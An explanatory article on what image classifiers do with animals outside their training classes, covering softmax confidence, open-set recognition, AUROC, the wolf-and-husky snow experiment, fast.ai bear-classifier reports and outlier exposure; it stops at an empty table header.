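# What image classifiers do with animals they were never trained on

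## How a classifier turns a picture into one of its labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Ecologists use classifiers to sort photographs from automatic cameras in forests and savannas, and phones use them to group pictures by content. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. The labels on the list are the classifier's known classes. An animal that belongs to none of these classes is called an unseen animal, even if the camera has photographed it many times.

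Two classes from the training data, wolf and husky, are enough to show how a classifier picks a label. The pair became well known through a 2016 experiment. This section follows one photograph of a wolf from the file to the classifier's answer.

### From pixels to a label

The picture is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers (red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 numbers. The backbone, by far the largest part of the network, turns these layer by layer into a much shorter list of numbers called features. ResNet-18, a small network popular with researchers, produces 512 features, and the larger ResNet-50 produces 2,048. One feature might be high for pointed ears and another for a pale background, but most respond to mixtures that have no name. Developers often start with a backbone already trained on a larger collection of images, such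 as ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories.

The last layer then gives each known class a raw score, its logit. It holds one weight per feature for every class, multiplies, adds up, and adds a constant. With features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the logit of class $j$ is

$$o_j = w_{1j}x_1 + w_{2j}x_2 + \dots + w_{dj}x_d + b_j$$

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits of all $q$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

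$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{e^{o_1} + e^{o_2} + \dots + e^{o_q}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which the logits for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by the total gives softmax probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network's label is "chicken", and its confidence, meaning the largest softmax probability, is 69 per cent.

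The softmax doesn't affect which label the classifier picks, because the class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. It only converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 across the known classes, so no probability is left for "some other animal".

With two classes the formula shrinks to

$$p_{\text{wolf}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(o_{\text{wolf}} - o_{\text{husky}})}}$$

and only the difference between the logits counts. Suppose a photograph gets 6 for wolf and 2 for husky. The confidence in "wolf" is 98 per cent. Now suppose another photograph gets −6 for wolf and −10 for husky. Both scores are dismal, which might have served as a warning, but the difference is again 4 and the confidence is again 98 per cent.

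### What training does and does not teach

The weights come from training. The training procedure runs a labelled picture through the network and calculates a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the softmax gave to the correct class. In the textbook's example, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog, which got a probability of only 0.10. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, and goes on to the next picture.

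The loss keeps falling after the label is already right, because a probability of 0.99 for the correct class gives a lower loss than 0.69. *Softmax Regression* explains that once some set of last-layer weights separates all the training examples perfectly, multiplying those weights by a larger constant lowers the loss further. This moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but leaves the border between the classes where it was, so higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean the classifier knows more about the classes.

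A deeper limit is that every training example carries a known label. If the labels are wolf and husky, a feature that helps to separate the two lowers the loss, but one that separates both from bears does not, because the training set contains no bears. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this the centre of their argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They write that a network trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog matches some of the features that distinguish the two vehicles. In a small experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of the cats. Presumably almost any sign of fur was enough to tell a cat from a truck.

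The argument is strongest for a network trained from scratch. If the network uses a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, its features may well differ between a bear and a wolf, because ImageNet's categories include brown bears, red foxes and coyotes. But the last layer still has only two sets of weights, and no bear was among the examples used to train them. Rich features also do not guarantee a clean separation between familiar and unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues fitted a simple linear separator to the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. They gave it real examples from inside and outside the training classes, which no working system gets, and on the harder collections it still could not separate the two groups cleanly.

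### A wolf on grass and a bear in the snow

The training distribution is the kinds of picture that the training examples came from and how often each kind occurs. If someone collected wolves in snow and huskies in gardens, the training distribution is wolves in snow and huskies in gardens, even if the labels are just "wolf" and "husky". An out-of-distribution input is a picture of a kind that rarely or never occurs in the training distribution.

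A wolf on grass and a bear in the snow are both such inputs, but they are new in different ways. The wolf is a known class in new surroundings, which researchers call covariate shift. That term also covers blur, odd lighting, or a drawing in place of a photograph. The bear is a new class, which they call semantic shift. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) draw the two shifts as separate axes of one diagram. A picture can move along both axes at once, as a bear on grass would.

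The formal definitions differ slightly. Wang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a change in which label $Y$ goes with which picture $X$, while the distribution of pictures, $P(X)$, stays the same. This is hard to apply literally to a bear, because photographs of bears are also new, so $P(X)$ changes too. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives definitions that fit the animals better, in which covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ and, as a result, $P(X)$.

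A good classifier should still recognize the wolf on grass, because "wolf" is one of its labels, but it should decline to label the bear, because none of its labels is correct. A system that rejected every unusual picture would reject the wolf along with the bear.

### How close the animals are

New classes can also be closer to the known ones or further away. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders. The animals in the examples are related to the grey wolf (*Canis lupus*) as follows.

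| Animal | Scientific name | Smallest of these groups shared with the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | *Canis familiaris*, or *Canis lupus familiaris* | the species, if dogs count as domesticated wolves |
| Coyote | *Canis latrans* | the genus *Canis* |
| Red fox | *Vulpes vulpes* | the dog family, Canidae |
| Brown bear | *Ursus arctos* | the order Carnivora |

The two known classes are almost the same species, and many zoologists classify them as one. The bear shares only an order with them, and that order also includes cats, weasels and seals.

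How closely an animal is related to the known classes is a rough guide to what a network will do with it, because the network works from pixels. A chihuahua is the same species as a husky, but it looks far less like a wolf than a coyote does. Researchers call inputs near or far out-of-distribution depending on how closely they resemble the known classes. The coyote would be near, an airplane would be far, and the bear would fall somewhere between, depending on the features.

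### Closed sets and open sets

A closed-set classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes because of the geometry of its last layer. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) describes the softmax as dividing the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes. For a classifier that knows only wolves and huskies, one can imagine a map of all possible features with a single straight border across it. The classifier labels everything on one side wolf and everything on the other husky, at any distance from the border, even in regions with no training examples.

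Because a classifier has to choose one of its labels, it can give odd answers to unfamiliar pictures. *The unknown label problem* (2022), an informal blog post, describes a pet-breed classifier that labelled a photograph of an elephant "British shorthair", a breed of cat. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) reports that a network with ImageNet's thousand classes labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead", with low confidence (0.15 and 0.25). A two-class network cannot give such low confidence, because its two probabilities add up to one and the higher is therefore always at least 0.5, whatever is in the picture.

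Open-set recognition is the task of labelling the known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from any other class. People who evaluated face-recognition systems already used the term, because the person at the camera may not be in the database. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary, far from any actual dog, so the classifier labels it "dog".

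One remedy is to add a class called "other" and train it on assorted pictures, which helps with the kinds of things those pictures show. Bendale and Boult object that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object, so some inputs will always fall outside the "other" class too. The more common approach keeps the known classes as they are and adds a test. In the simplest version, which Bendale and Boult (2014) describe in *Towards Open World Recognition*, the system gives the label of the best-scoring class if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise outputs "unknown".

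### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

The number used in this test is called the rejection score. It can be the confidence, the raw logits, or the distance between the picture's features and those of the training pictures. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a choice that reduces one kind of error increases the other.

In an invented example, the wolf and husky classifier gets ten pictures, and each picture receives a score. A higher score means the picture is more likely to show a known class. The five pictures of wolves and huskies score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.70. The five pictures of animals the classifier was never trained on score 0.95, 0.85, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.55.

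| Threshold | Wolves and huskies that get a label | Unseen animals that wrongly get one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.87 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.65 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

No threshold separates all the known animals from the unseen ones, because one unseen animal scores 0.95, higher than three of the known ones. Plotting the two columns against each other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. More simply, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, the interpretation used in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The five known and five unseen pictures here form 25 pairs. The known pictures at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five unseen ones, those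 at 0.93 and 0.88 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than two. The known picture therefore scores higher in 20 of the pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly give 1.

Real results cover most of that range. Wang and colleagues scored pictures by the plain confidence of a small network trained on ten classes of tiny pictures, and the AUROC averaged 0.93 against six unrelated picture collections. It was 0.80 when they took both the known and the unseen classes from TinyImageNet, a harder collection. For the dogs given to the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a score based on distance between features reached 0.537, hardly better than chance.

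An AUROC depends on which unseen pictures are in the test. Testers usually hold back some classes from training and use them as the "unknown" animals, so these are animals they had already thought of. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the wolves that pass are labelled "wolf", which requires a separate count of accuracy, and it doesn't supply a threshold. Bendale and Boult point out that an absolute threshold is hard to calibrate because the right value depends on the unknown inputs, which nobody has when choosing it.

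## The wolf and husky classifier of 2016, and what it would call a bear

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), at the University of Washington, deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions, and they wanted to know whether LIME could help people find the hidden flaw.

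### How the classifier worked

The researchers picked 20 training pictures by hand, with snow in the background of every wolf picture and none of the husky pictures. They ran the pictures through Inception, a network Google had already trained on other photographs, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer, which shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping only the largest one in each small neighbourhood. This layer is near the start of the network, where the numbers mostly describe edges and patches of colour at particular places in the picture, and none corresponds to a snout or a tail.

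They trained a logistic regression, the two-class version of the last layer described earlier, on these features. With so many features and only 20 pictures, many settings of the weights would have separated the wolves from the huskies perfectly. Relying on snow was presumably the easiest way to separate them, because it covered a large area and appeared in every wolf picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues then ran the classifier on 60 more pictures. It predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They don't report its accuracy on the 60 pictures or its confidence in any of the predictions.

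Later accounts often leave out that the fault was deliberate. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022), for example, presents the case as a typical example of unwanted bias in a neural network with reasonable accuracy. But the part trained on wolves and huskies was a logistic regression, and it learned to rely on snow because the three researchers had chosen the pictures to make it do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary wolf and husky classifiers make this mistake.

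### What the students noticed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right, but it labeled one wolf without snow "husky" and one husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the questions again.

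To explain a classification, LIME divides the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, called superpixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of the patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest positive weights, which for the husky in snow were mostly patches of snow.

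| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three evaluators independently read the students' reasoning, and the majority decided whether a student had named snow, the background or something equivalent. The change is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample is small. They also describe no comparison group that only looked at the pictures a second time. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, since both mistakes among the ten pictures were clear clues to it.

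In *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023), a bachelor's student at Utrecht University, repeated the part of the experiment that needs no human subjects. The student trained a logistic regression directly on the pixel colours of ten pictures of wolves in snow and ten of huskies without snow. It correctly labelled seven of ten test pictures with the same arrangement. It labelled another picture, of a husky in a snowy landscape, "wolf", and LIME again highlighted mainly the white areas. The explanations were not very stable. They changed with the random choice of patches, and when van Busschbach covered the patches with black instead of grey.

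For a husky without snow, LIME gave every patch a weight of zero, so it produced no explanation. Covering patches with grey never adds white to a picture, so the classifier labelled every altered copy "husky" too. The classifier therefore used "husky" for any picture without enough white in the right places, whether or not anything in it looked like a dog, and its label for a bear would also depend on that white.

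### Applying the rule to foxes, coyotes and bears

The rule Ribeiro and colleagues describe does not depend on the animal, so it is easy to apply to animals outside the training set.

| Picture | Label that the rule implies |
|---|---|
| Red fox in a green forest | husky |
| Red fox on snow | wolf |
| Coyote on dark soil | husky |
| Coyote on snow | wolf |
| Brown bear on grass | husky |
| Polar bear on snow | wolf |

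The two bears are close relatives but get different labels, while the brown bear gets the same label as the fox in the forest. The coyote on snow gets a nearly correct label only by accident. A coyote on pale sand might well be labeled "wolf" too, since a light background at the bottom of the picture was enough. The label for a polar bear on dark rock is harder to predict, because its white fur could fill the lower part of the picture and the classifier was never trained to separate animals from backgrounds.

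All of these answers are inferences. Ribeiro and colleagues report tests only on wolves and huskies, as does van Busschbach, and nobody seems to have published a replication with foxes, coyotes or bears. *Neural Network Sensitivity Map*, a page of worked examples from the software company Wolfram, warns that a network that has learned the snow cue may label a deer in snow "wolf", but it doesn't report a test of this. The rule summarizes results from 60 pictures and might not hold for a large dark animal that fills the frame. It also predicts only the label, not how confident the classifier would be.

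The closest measurement comes from a bird classifier. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with most of the waterbirds in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land. They then gave it scenes of water and land with neither kind of bird in them. The background was usually enough to decide the label, with 93.9 per cent of the water scenes labelled "waterbird" and 80.7 per cent of the land scenes labelled "landbird". The label for a polar bear on snow is harder to predict, because the bear's own features could pull it either way.

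### A classifier without the snow flaw

Suppose someone repairs the classifier by collecting thousands of pictures of wolves and huskies, with both animals shown equally often on snow, grass, rock and carpet, and training a modern network on them. The new classifier gets nearly all new wolf and husky pictures right without using the background. They then give it the picture of the brown bear on grass.

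Given a picture of a bear, the network can still only output "wolf" or "husky". The output depends on features that helped distinguish wolves from huskies. These could include a curled tail, a pale mask around the face, or the blue eyes that many huskies have. A brown bear has none of these, so "wolf" would be a reasonable guess. A panda, with its strongly patterned face, might be labeled "husky". If the backbone was pretrained, it may already have processed pictures of bears, but that would not give the classifier a third label.

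The forced choice can also come with very high confidence. Packt's *8.2 Detecting out-of-distribution data*, a textbook section, cites an example from an earlier chapter in which a cat and dog classifier labelled a photograph of a parachute "dog" with more than 99 per cent confidence. Two calculations with invented numbers show how a picture that fits neither label can get such a score.

### The same confidence from very different logits

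As in the earlier example, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a bear can be labelled a wolf as confidently as an actual wolf. For example, if the repaired classifier gives a picture of a wolf logits of 2.0 for wolf and 0.5 for husky, and a picture of a bear −3.0 and −4.5, the difference is 1.5 in both cases.

| | Wolf picture | Bear picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for wolf | 2.0 | −3.0 |
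| Logit for husky | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Exponential of the wolf logit | 7.389 | 0.0498 |
| Exponential of the husky logit | 1.649 | 0.0111 |
| Sum of the exponentials | 9.038 | 0.0609 |
| Probability of "wolf" | 82% | 82% |

Both of the bear's logits are 5 lower than the wolf's, so both exponentials are smaller by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148. The factor cancels in the softmax, and so does any number $c$ added to both logits:

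$$\frac{e^{o_{\text{wolf}}+c}}{e^{o_{\text{wolf}}+c}+e^{o_{\text{husky}}+c}} = \frac{e^{o_{\text{wolf}}}}{e^{o_{\text{wolf}}}+e^{o_{\text{husky}}}}$$

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) describes this as an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits. An ordinary classifier doesn't use it, but a rejection score could.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes had a confidence of 1.0 for a picture from one of those classes and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which belonged to none of them. The paper also gives a score for each, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw logits. It was 11.19 for the picture from a known class and 7.11 for the house number. In the invented example, the same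 score is 2.20 for the wolf and −2.80 for the bear.

The gain held beyond a single pair of pictures, but it was far from complete. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the known pictures passed, then counted how many pictures from six unrelated collections also passed. With plain confidence as the rejection score, 51 per cent passed, compared with 33 per cent for the score from the logits.

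The level of the logits is also unreliable. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) points out that the usual training losses depend only on the differences between the scores for one input, so training never fixes their common level. The cross-entropy loss of the wolf and husky classifier, for instance, stays the same when both logits rise or fall by the same amount. Nothing in the training pushes a bear's logits down. If they are low, this is a by-product of how the network computes its features, and another network might give the bear high logits. Marín's program chooses among short text options, but the argument concerns the softmax and applies equally to pictures.

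Even a probability of 50 per cent is ambiguous. As Marín notes, options that fit equally badly get the same probabilities as options that fit equally well. Both a cross between a wolf and a husky and a picture of a chair could get 50 per cent for each label.

### What Bayes' rule does with a picture that fits neither class

The second calculation starts from the pictures. Imagine that one could work out how probable a given picture is among all pictures of wolves, and how probable it is among all pictures of huskies. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods. Bayes' rule turns them into the probability of each class. If wolves and huskies are equally common, the rule is

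$$P(\text{wolf} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{wolf})}{P(x \mid \text{wolf}) + P(x \mid \text{husky})}$$

where $x$ is the picture. Now let $x$ be a picture of a bear, with a likelihood of $10^{-9}$ under "wolf" and $10^{-12}$ under "husky". Then

$$P(\text{wolf} \mid x) = \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-9} + 10^{-12}} = \frac{1}{1.001} \approx 0.999$$

The probability of "wolf" is 99.9 per cent, although such a picture would turn up only once among a billion pictures of wolves. A picture with likelihoods of $10^{-2}$ for "wolf" and $10^{-5}$ for "husky" would be a fairly ordinary wolf, and it gets the same 99.9 per cent, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, which is a thousand to one in both cases. In logits, this ratio is a difference of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

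The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the picture shows either a wolf or a husky. If we add a third class, "bear", that is as common as the other two, and the picture has a likelihood of $10^{-4}$ under it, the probability of "wolf" drops from 99.9 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. Even if only one picture in a thousand shows a bear, the probability of "bear" is 99.5 per cent. "Wolf" is still a thousand times more probable than "husky", but that ratio is no longer very informative about the picture. A two-class classifier in effect gives bears a prior probability of zero, which no evidence in the picture can raise.

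Such a classifier therefore gives the probability that an animal is a wolf or a husky, assuming that it is one of the two. This is what the user wants to know when the animal is a wolf or a husky. For a bear that assumption is false, so the 99.9 per cent is no evidence that the animal is a wolf. A real network does not compute likelihoods, and only experiments can show how confident it is on images very different from its training data.

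### A misleading cue and a missing class

The 2016 classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, so it labels a wolf on grass "husky" and would label a brown bear on grass "husky" too. The wolf is mislabeled because of what researchers call a spurious correlation, since snow goes with wolves in the training pictures but does not make an animal a wolf. The bear would be mislabeled even if the classifier ignored snow, because it has no label for bears. All the errors that Ribeiro and colleagues report are of the first kind, because they tested only animals that the classifier had a label for.

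Networks can also rely on misleading cues when nobody has deliberately trained them badly. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines how a network separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, two breeds that look very similar. The network relied mostly on parts of dogs' heads, but also on grass and the tops of human heads. The researchers took sixty pictures for which the network gave "husky" an average probability of 0.377, more than it gave "malamute", and pasted a person into the lower right of each. The average for "husky" fell to 0.265, level with "malamute". When they pasted in a blank patch instead, it fell only to 0.342.

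Better pictures of the known classes can fix this fault. The background has to vary within each class, which for the snow cue means including wolves on grass and huskies in snow. Having the same number of pictures of each class is not enough. In *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog breeds on different backgrounds, every breed had the same number of training pictures, but in one test the most common wrong label for dachshunds was "Labrador". Those dachshunds were on snow, the most common background for Labradors in training.

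A different training method may also help. Fast Forward Labs, an applied research group, compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization on pictures of coyotes and raccoons. Invariant risk minimization favours features whose link to the label stays the same across groups of training pictures, such as those taken in different places. In one example, LIME highlighted the coyote's body for the network trained this way.

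Neither remedy gives a bear a correct label. Removing the reliance on snow may change which wrong label a polar bear on snow gets, and it could make the bear easier to reject. The bird experiment offers some evidence on this. Ming and colleagues trained some versions of their network on pictures in which the background matched the bird 90 per cent of the time, and others on pictures in which it matched only half the time, so that the background gave no information about the class. They used the score from the logits, again with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the known birds.

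| Pictures with neither kind of bird | Passed as known, background matched in 90% of training pictures | Passed as known, background matched in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes of water and land | 74% | 60% |
| House numbers | 44% | 15% |

Removing the cue helped a lot with house numbers. The gain with the scenes is uncertain, because the results of the four training runs had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. On average, more than half of the scenes still passed as birds that the network was trained on.

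To handle a missing class, a classifier needs a different list of possible answers. One option is to add an answer like the "other" class described earlier. In Marín's text experiments, most of the improvement came from training with examples in which no option fits, and the exact formula mattered less. The other option is to add the missing class itself. In *Small success*, a post on the forum for the online course fast.ai, a student reports training a classifier on malamutes, huskies, coyotes and wolves and getting about 90 per cent accuracy. That classifier can label a coyote correctly, but it will still label a fox as one of the four.

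## A three-bear classifier shown things that are not bears

In an early lesson of the online course fast.ai, students build a classifier that tells grizzly bears, black bears and teddy bears apart. They download a few hundred pictures from a web search, set aside a fifth for validation, and train a small pretrained network on the rest. The lesson also shows how to put the classifier on a web page with an upload button, and many students then upload something that isn't a bear.

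### What the students saw

In the forum thread *Horrible results in lesson 2 (bears classification)*, one student's classifier mislabelled only about 3 per cent of the pictures used to check it, but it labelled a picture the student called random "grizzly" with 80 per cent confidence. Another student, in *Dealing With Uncertainty and Out-Of-Class Predictions?*, found that a classifier labelled a picture of a desk as some type of bear. A blog post, *Multi-Label Classification* (2021), describes a bear classifier that confidently labelled a Maine Coon, a large long-haired cat, "teddy bear".

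The most extreme case comes from a related exercise in which students train a classifier to tell birds from forests. In *[Lesson 1] Bird/Forest classifier predicts "Bird" for unrelated images*, a student reports that the classifier consistently labelled photographs of a car or a book "bird" with over 99 per cent confidence. Presumably a photograph with a single object in the middle looks more like a typical bird photograph than like one of a forest.

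These reports come from forums and blogs, not controlled tests. People are also more likely to post about a ridiculous answer than a dull one, so the reports can't show how often ridiculous answers occur.

In the thread *For bear classification model does model actually trained based on color*, a student's classifier had labelled a black teddy bear "black bear", although "teddy bear" was one of its three labels. Another member suspected that the classifier relied heavily on colour. Most black bears are black and most teddy bears are not, so using colour would lower the training loss, as using snow did for the wolves. The same member suggested adding black teddy bears to the training pictures and testing the classifier on black objects unrelated to bears. A black suitcase labelled "black bear" would be weak evidence by itself, because the classifier has to give the suitcase one of the three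 labels whatever it relies on. It would be much better evidence if the same suitcase in brown got a different label. Nobody in the thread reports trying this.

### A confidence threshold

The student with the desk suggested that the classifier could answer "unknown" whenever no class reached 95 per cent. This would have caught the random picture, which scored 80 per cent, but not the car or the book. Another member doubted that it would work for bears either, and expected the classifier to label pizzas as some sort of bear with high confidence.

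The softmax makes high confidence easy to reach. If the two losing classes have equal logits, the winning logit has to be 2.1 higher than them for 80 per cent confidence, 3.6 for 95 per cent and 5.3 for 99 per cent. Even for a picture that fits none of the classes, a moderately larger lead turns a doubtful answer into a nearly certain one. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent would help only if real bears usually scored higher than cars and books.

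### Separate yes-or-no outputs

Other students recommended replacing the softmax. In multi-label classification, which the course teaches in a later lesson, the network answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class, so a picture can get several labels or none. Each logit $o$ goes through the sigmoid function on its own:

$$\sigma(o) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-o}}$$

The result is above 50 per cent if the logit is positive and below 50 per cent if it is negative. If a picture of a desk gets three negative logits, all three results are below 50 per cent.

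| Class | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grizzly bear | −2 | 33% | 12% |
| Black bear | −1.5 | 55% | 18% |
| Teddy bear | −3 | 12% | 5% |

Unlike the softmax probabilities, the sigmoid outputs don't have to add up to one. With a threshold of 50 per cent, all three answers are "no", and the program can report that it found no bear.

The students have to retrain the network for this to work. Softmax training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so another network might assign logits of 3, 3.5 and 2 to the same desk, and the sigmoids would be 95, 97 and 88 per cent. Training with sigmoids gives each output its own loss. Each picture of a grizzly is then used to raise the grizzly logit and push the other two below zero, whatever the differences between the logits.

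Retraining still used only pictures of bears. Each picture was labelled "yes" for exactly one of the three classes, so the network could learn "teddy bear" as "neither of the other two". For example, a feature $w$ might be 1 for live bears and 0 for teddy bears, and the network might compute the teddy logit as $4 - 8w$. Teddy bears then get a logit of 4, or a probability of 98 per cent, and live bears get −4, or 2 per cent. This rule works very well on the training pictures. A desk shows no sign of a live bear either, so $w$ is 0 and the network gives it a 98 per cent probability of being a teddy bear.

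A student in the thread *Wrong identification on uploading* had converted the bear classifier to separate outputs, and it appeared to label anything that didn't look like a grizzly or a black bear as a "teddy bear". The student blamed the great variety of the teddy pictures and eventually added a fourth category.

Larger-scale measurements also suggest that sigmoids alone don't help much. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested how well the networks' highest output separated these classes from unrelated pictures. The average AUROC was 0.888 with sigmoids and 0.893 with a softmax.

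### An "other" class

A network trained with a fourth class, "other", learns whatever separates the pictures in that class from pictures of bears. If those pictures show desks, cars and pizzas, the absence of fur may be enough to tell them apart. A moose in a forest has fur and appears in the same surroundings as grizzlies, so the network could still label it "grizzly".

The choice of pictures therefore depends on what users are likely to upload. One member of the thread about the desk thought a random sample of everyday photographs would be enough if the aim was only to avoid silly answers, but recommended collecting a more relevant set for large animals that resemble bears. Another member had trained a network to separate animal calls from "nothing" in sound recordings, and found it very hard because the "nothing" recordings had so little in common.

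Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, measured how well an "other" class works on kinds of images absent from training. In one test, the known classes were some of ImageNet's dog breeds, and the network was trained with further breeds as "other". They then tested it on new pictures of those further breeds and on other four-legged animals it had never trained on. They compared this with ordinary training and with a method that adds no class but trains the network to give all known classes equal probabilities for the "other" pictures. To decide whether to reject a picture, they used the highest probability the network gave to any known class.

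| Training | AUROC, breeds used as "other" | AUROC, new four-legged animals |
|---|---|---|
| Known breeds only | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| With an "other" class | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| With equal probabilities | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The "other" class helped a lot with the breeds it had been trained on but did not help with the new animals. Bisgin and colleagues ran two more tests with different groups of classes, and in both, the extra class raised the AUROC for new kinds of pictures by only about 0.01.

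Bisgin and colleagues prefer a measure that also reflects whether the known dogs are labelled correctly. They set the threshold so that one in ten of the new animals passes as a known dog, then calculate the share of known dogs that both pass and get the correct breed. This share was 44 per cent with ordinary training, 40 per cent with the "other" class and 48 per cent with equal probabilities. None of these results is good, but telling dog breeds apart is hard. Without any rejection, the three networks got between 66 and 68 per cent right.

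Equal probabilities did better than the extra class in nearly all of Bisgin and colleagues' comparisons. They suspect it is a bad idea to force very different pictures into one region of the feature space, as a single "other" class does. However, the comparison isn't entirely clean, because they gave the "other" pictures reduced weight when training the extra class but full weight when training for equal probabilities. They reduced the weight because these pictures outnumbered those of any known class.

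### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, also trains for equal probabilities, but with a very broad set of outside pictures. The hope is that the network learns general signs that a picture is unfamiliar. For each known picture $x$ with the correct class $y$, and each outside picture $x'$, the loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \ln p_j(x') \right)$$

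where $q$ is the number of known classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outside pictures, which was 0.5 for images. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The term in brackets is smallest when all classes get the same probability.

If the three-bear classifier labels a desk "grizzly" with 99 per cent confidence and splits the rest evenly between the other two bears, the term in brackets is 3.54. It falls to 1.61 at 80 per cent and to its minimum of 1.10 when each class gets one third. Training therefore gives the largest penalty to the most confident wrong answers, which a threshold misses. The program still needs a threshold to turn low confidence into "unknown".

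Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on the known classes, then trained them for ten more passes with outside pictures. For CIFAR-10, these came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, from which the researchers removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. The test pictures came from other collections and included textures, scenes, house numbers and artificial noise.

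| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | Known pictures wrongly rejected before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 35% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66% | 14% |

The last two columns use a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the outside pictures. The improvement for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, is especially large.

The outside pictures had to be real and varied. When the researchers made them by adding noise to known pictures, the network learned to spot the noise but got no better at spotting anything else. Variety mattered more than quantity. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 network to classes from a related collection, the precision of its alarms, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 78.5 per cent with ten classes to 85.1 per cent with 30, but hardly rose further with 50. Outlier exposure also improved networks with sigmoids, which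 reached an AUROC of 0.971, and networks with a separate reject class, but neither did as well as the softmax with equal probabilities.

In later tests by Wang and colleagues, the benefit depended heavily on the test. For small pictures, they used a cleaned set of 300,000 outside pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues provide with their code for *outlier exposure*. For bird species, they used either photographs of places or YFCC15M, a general collection of about 15 million photographs.

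| Known classes | Unseen pictures | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
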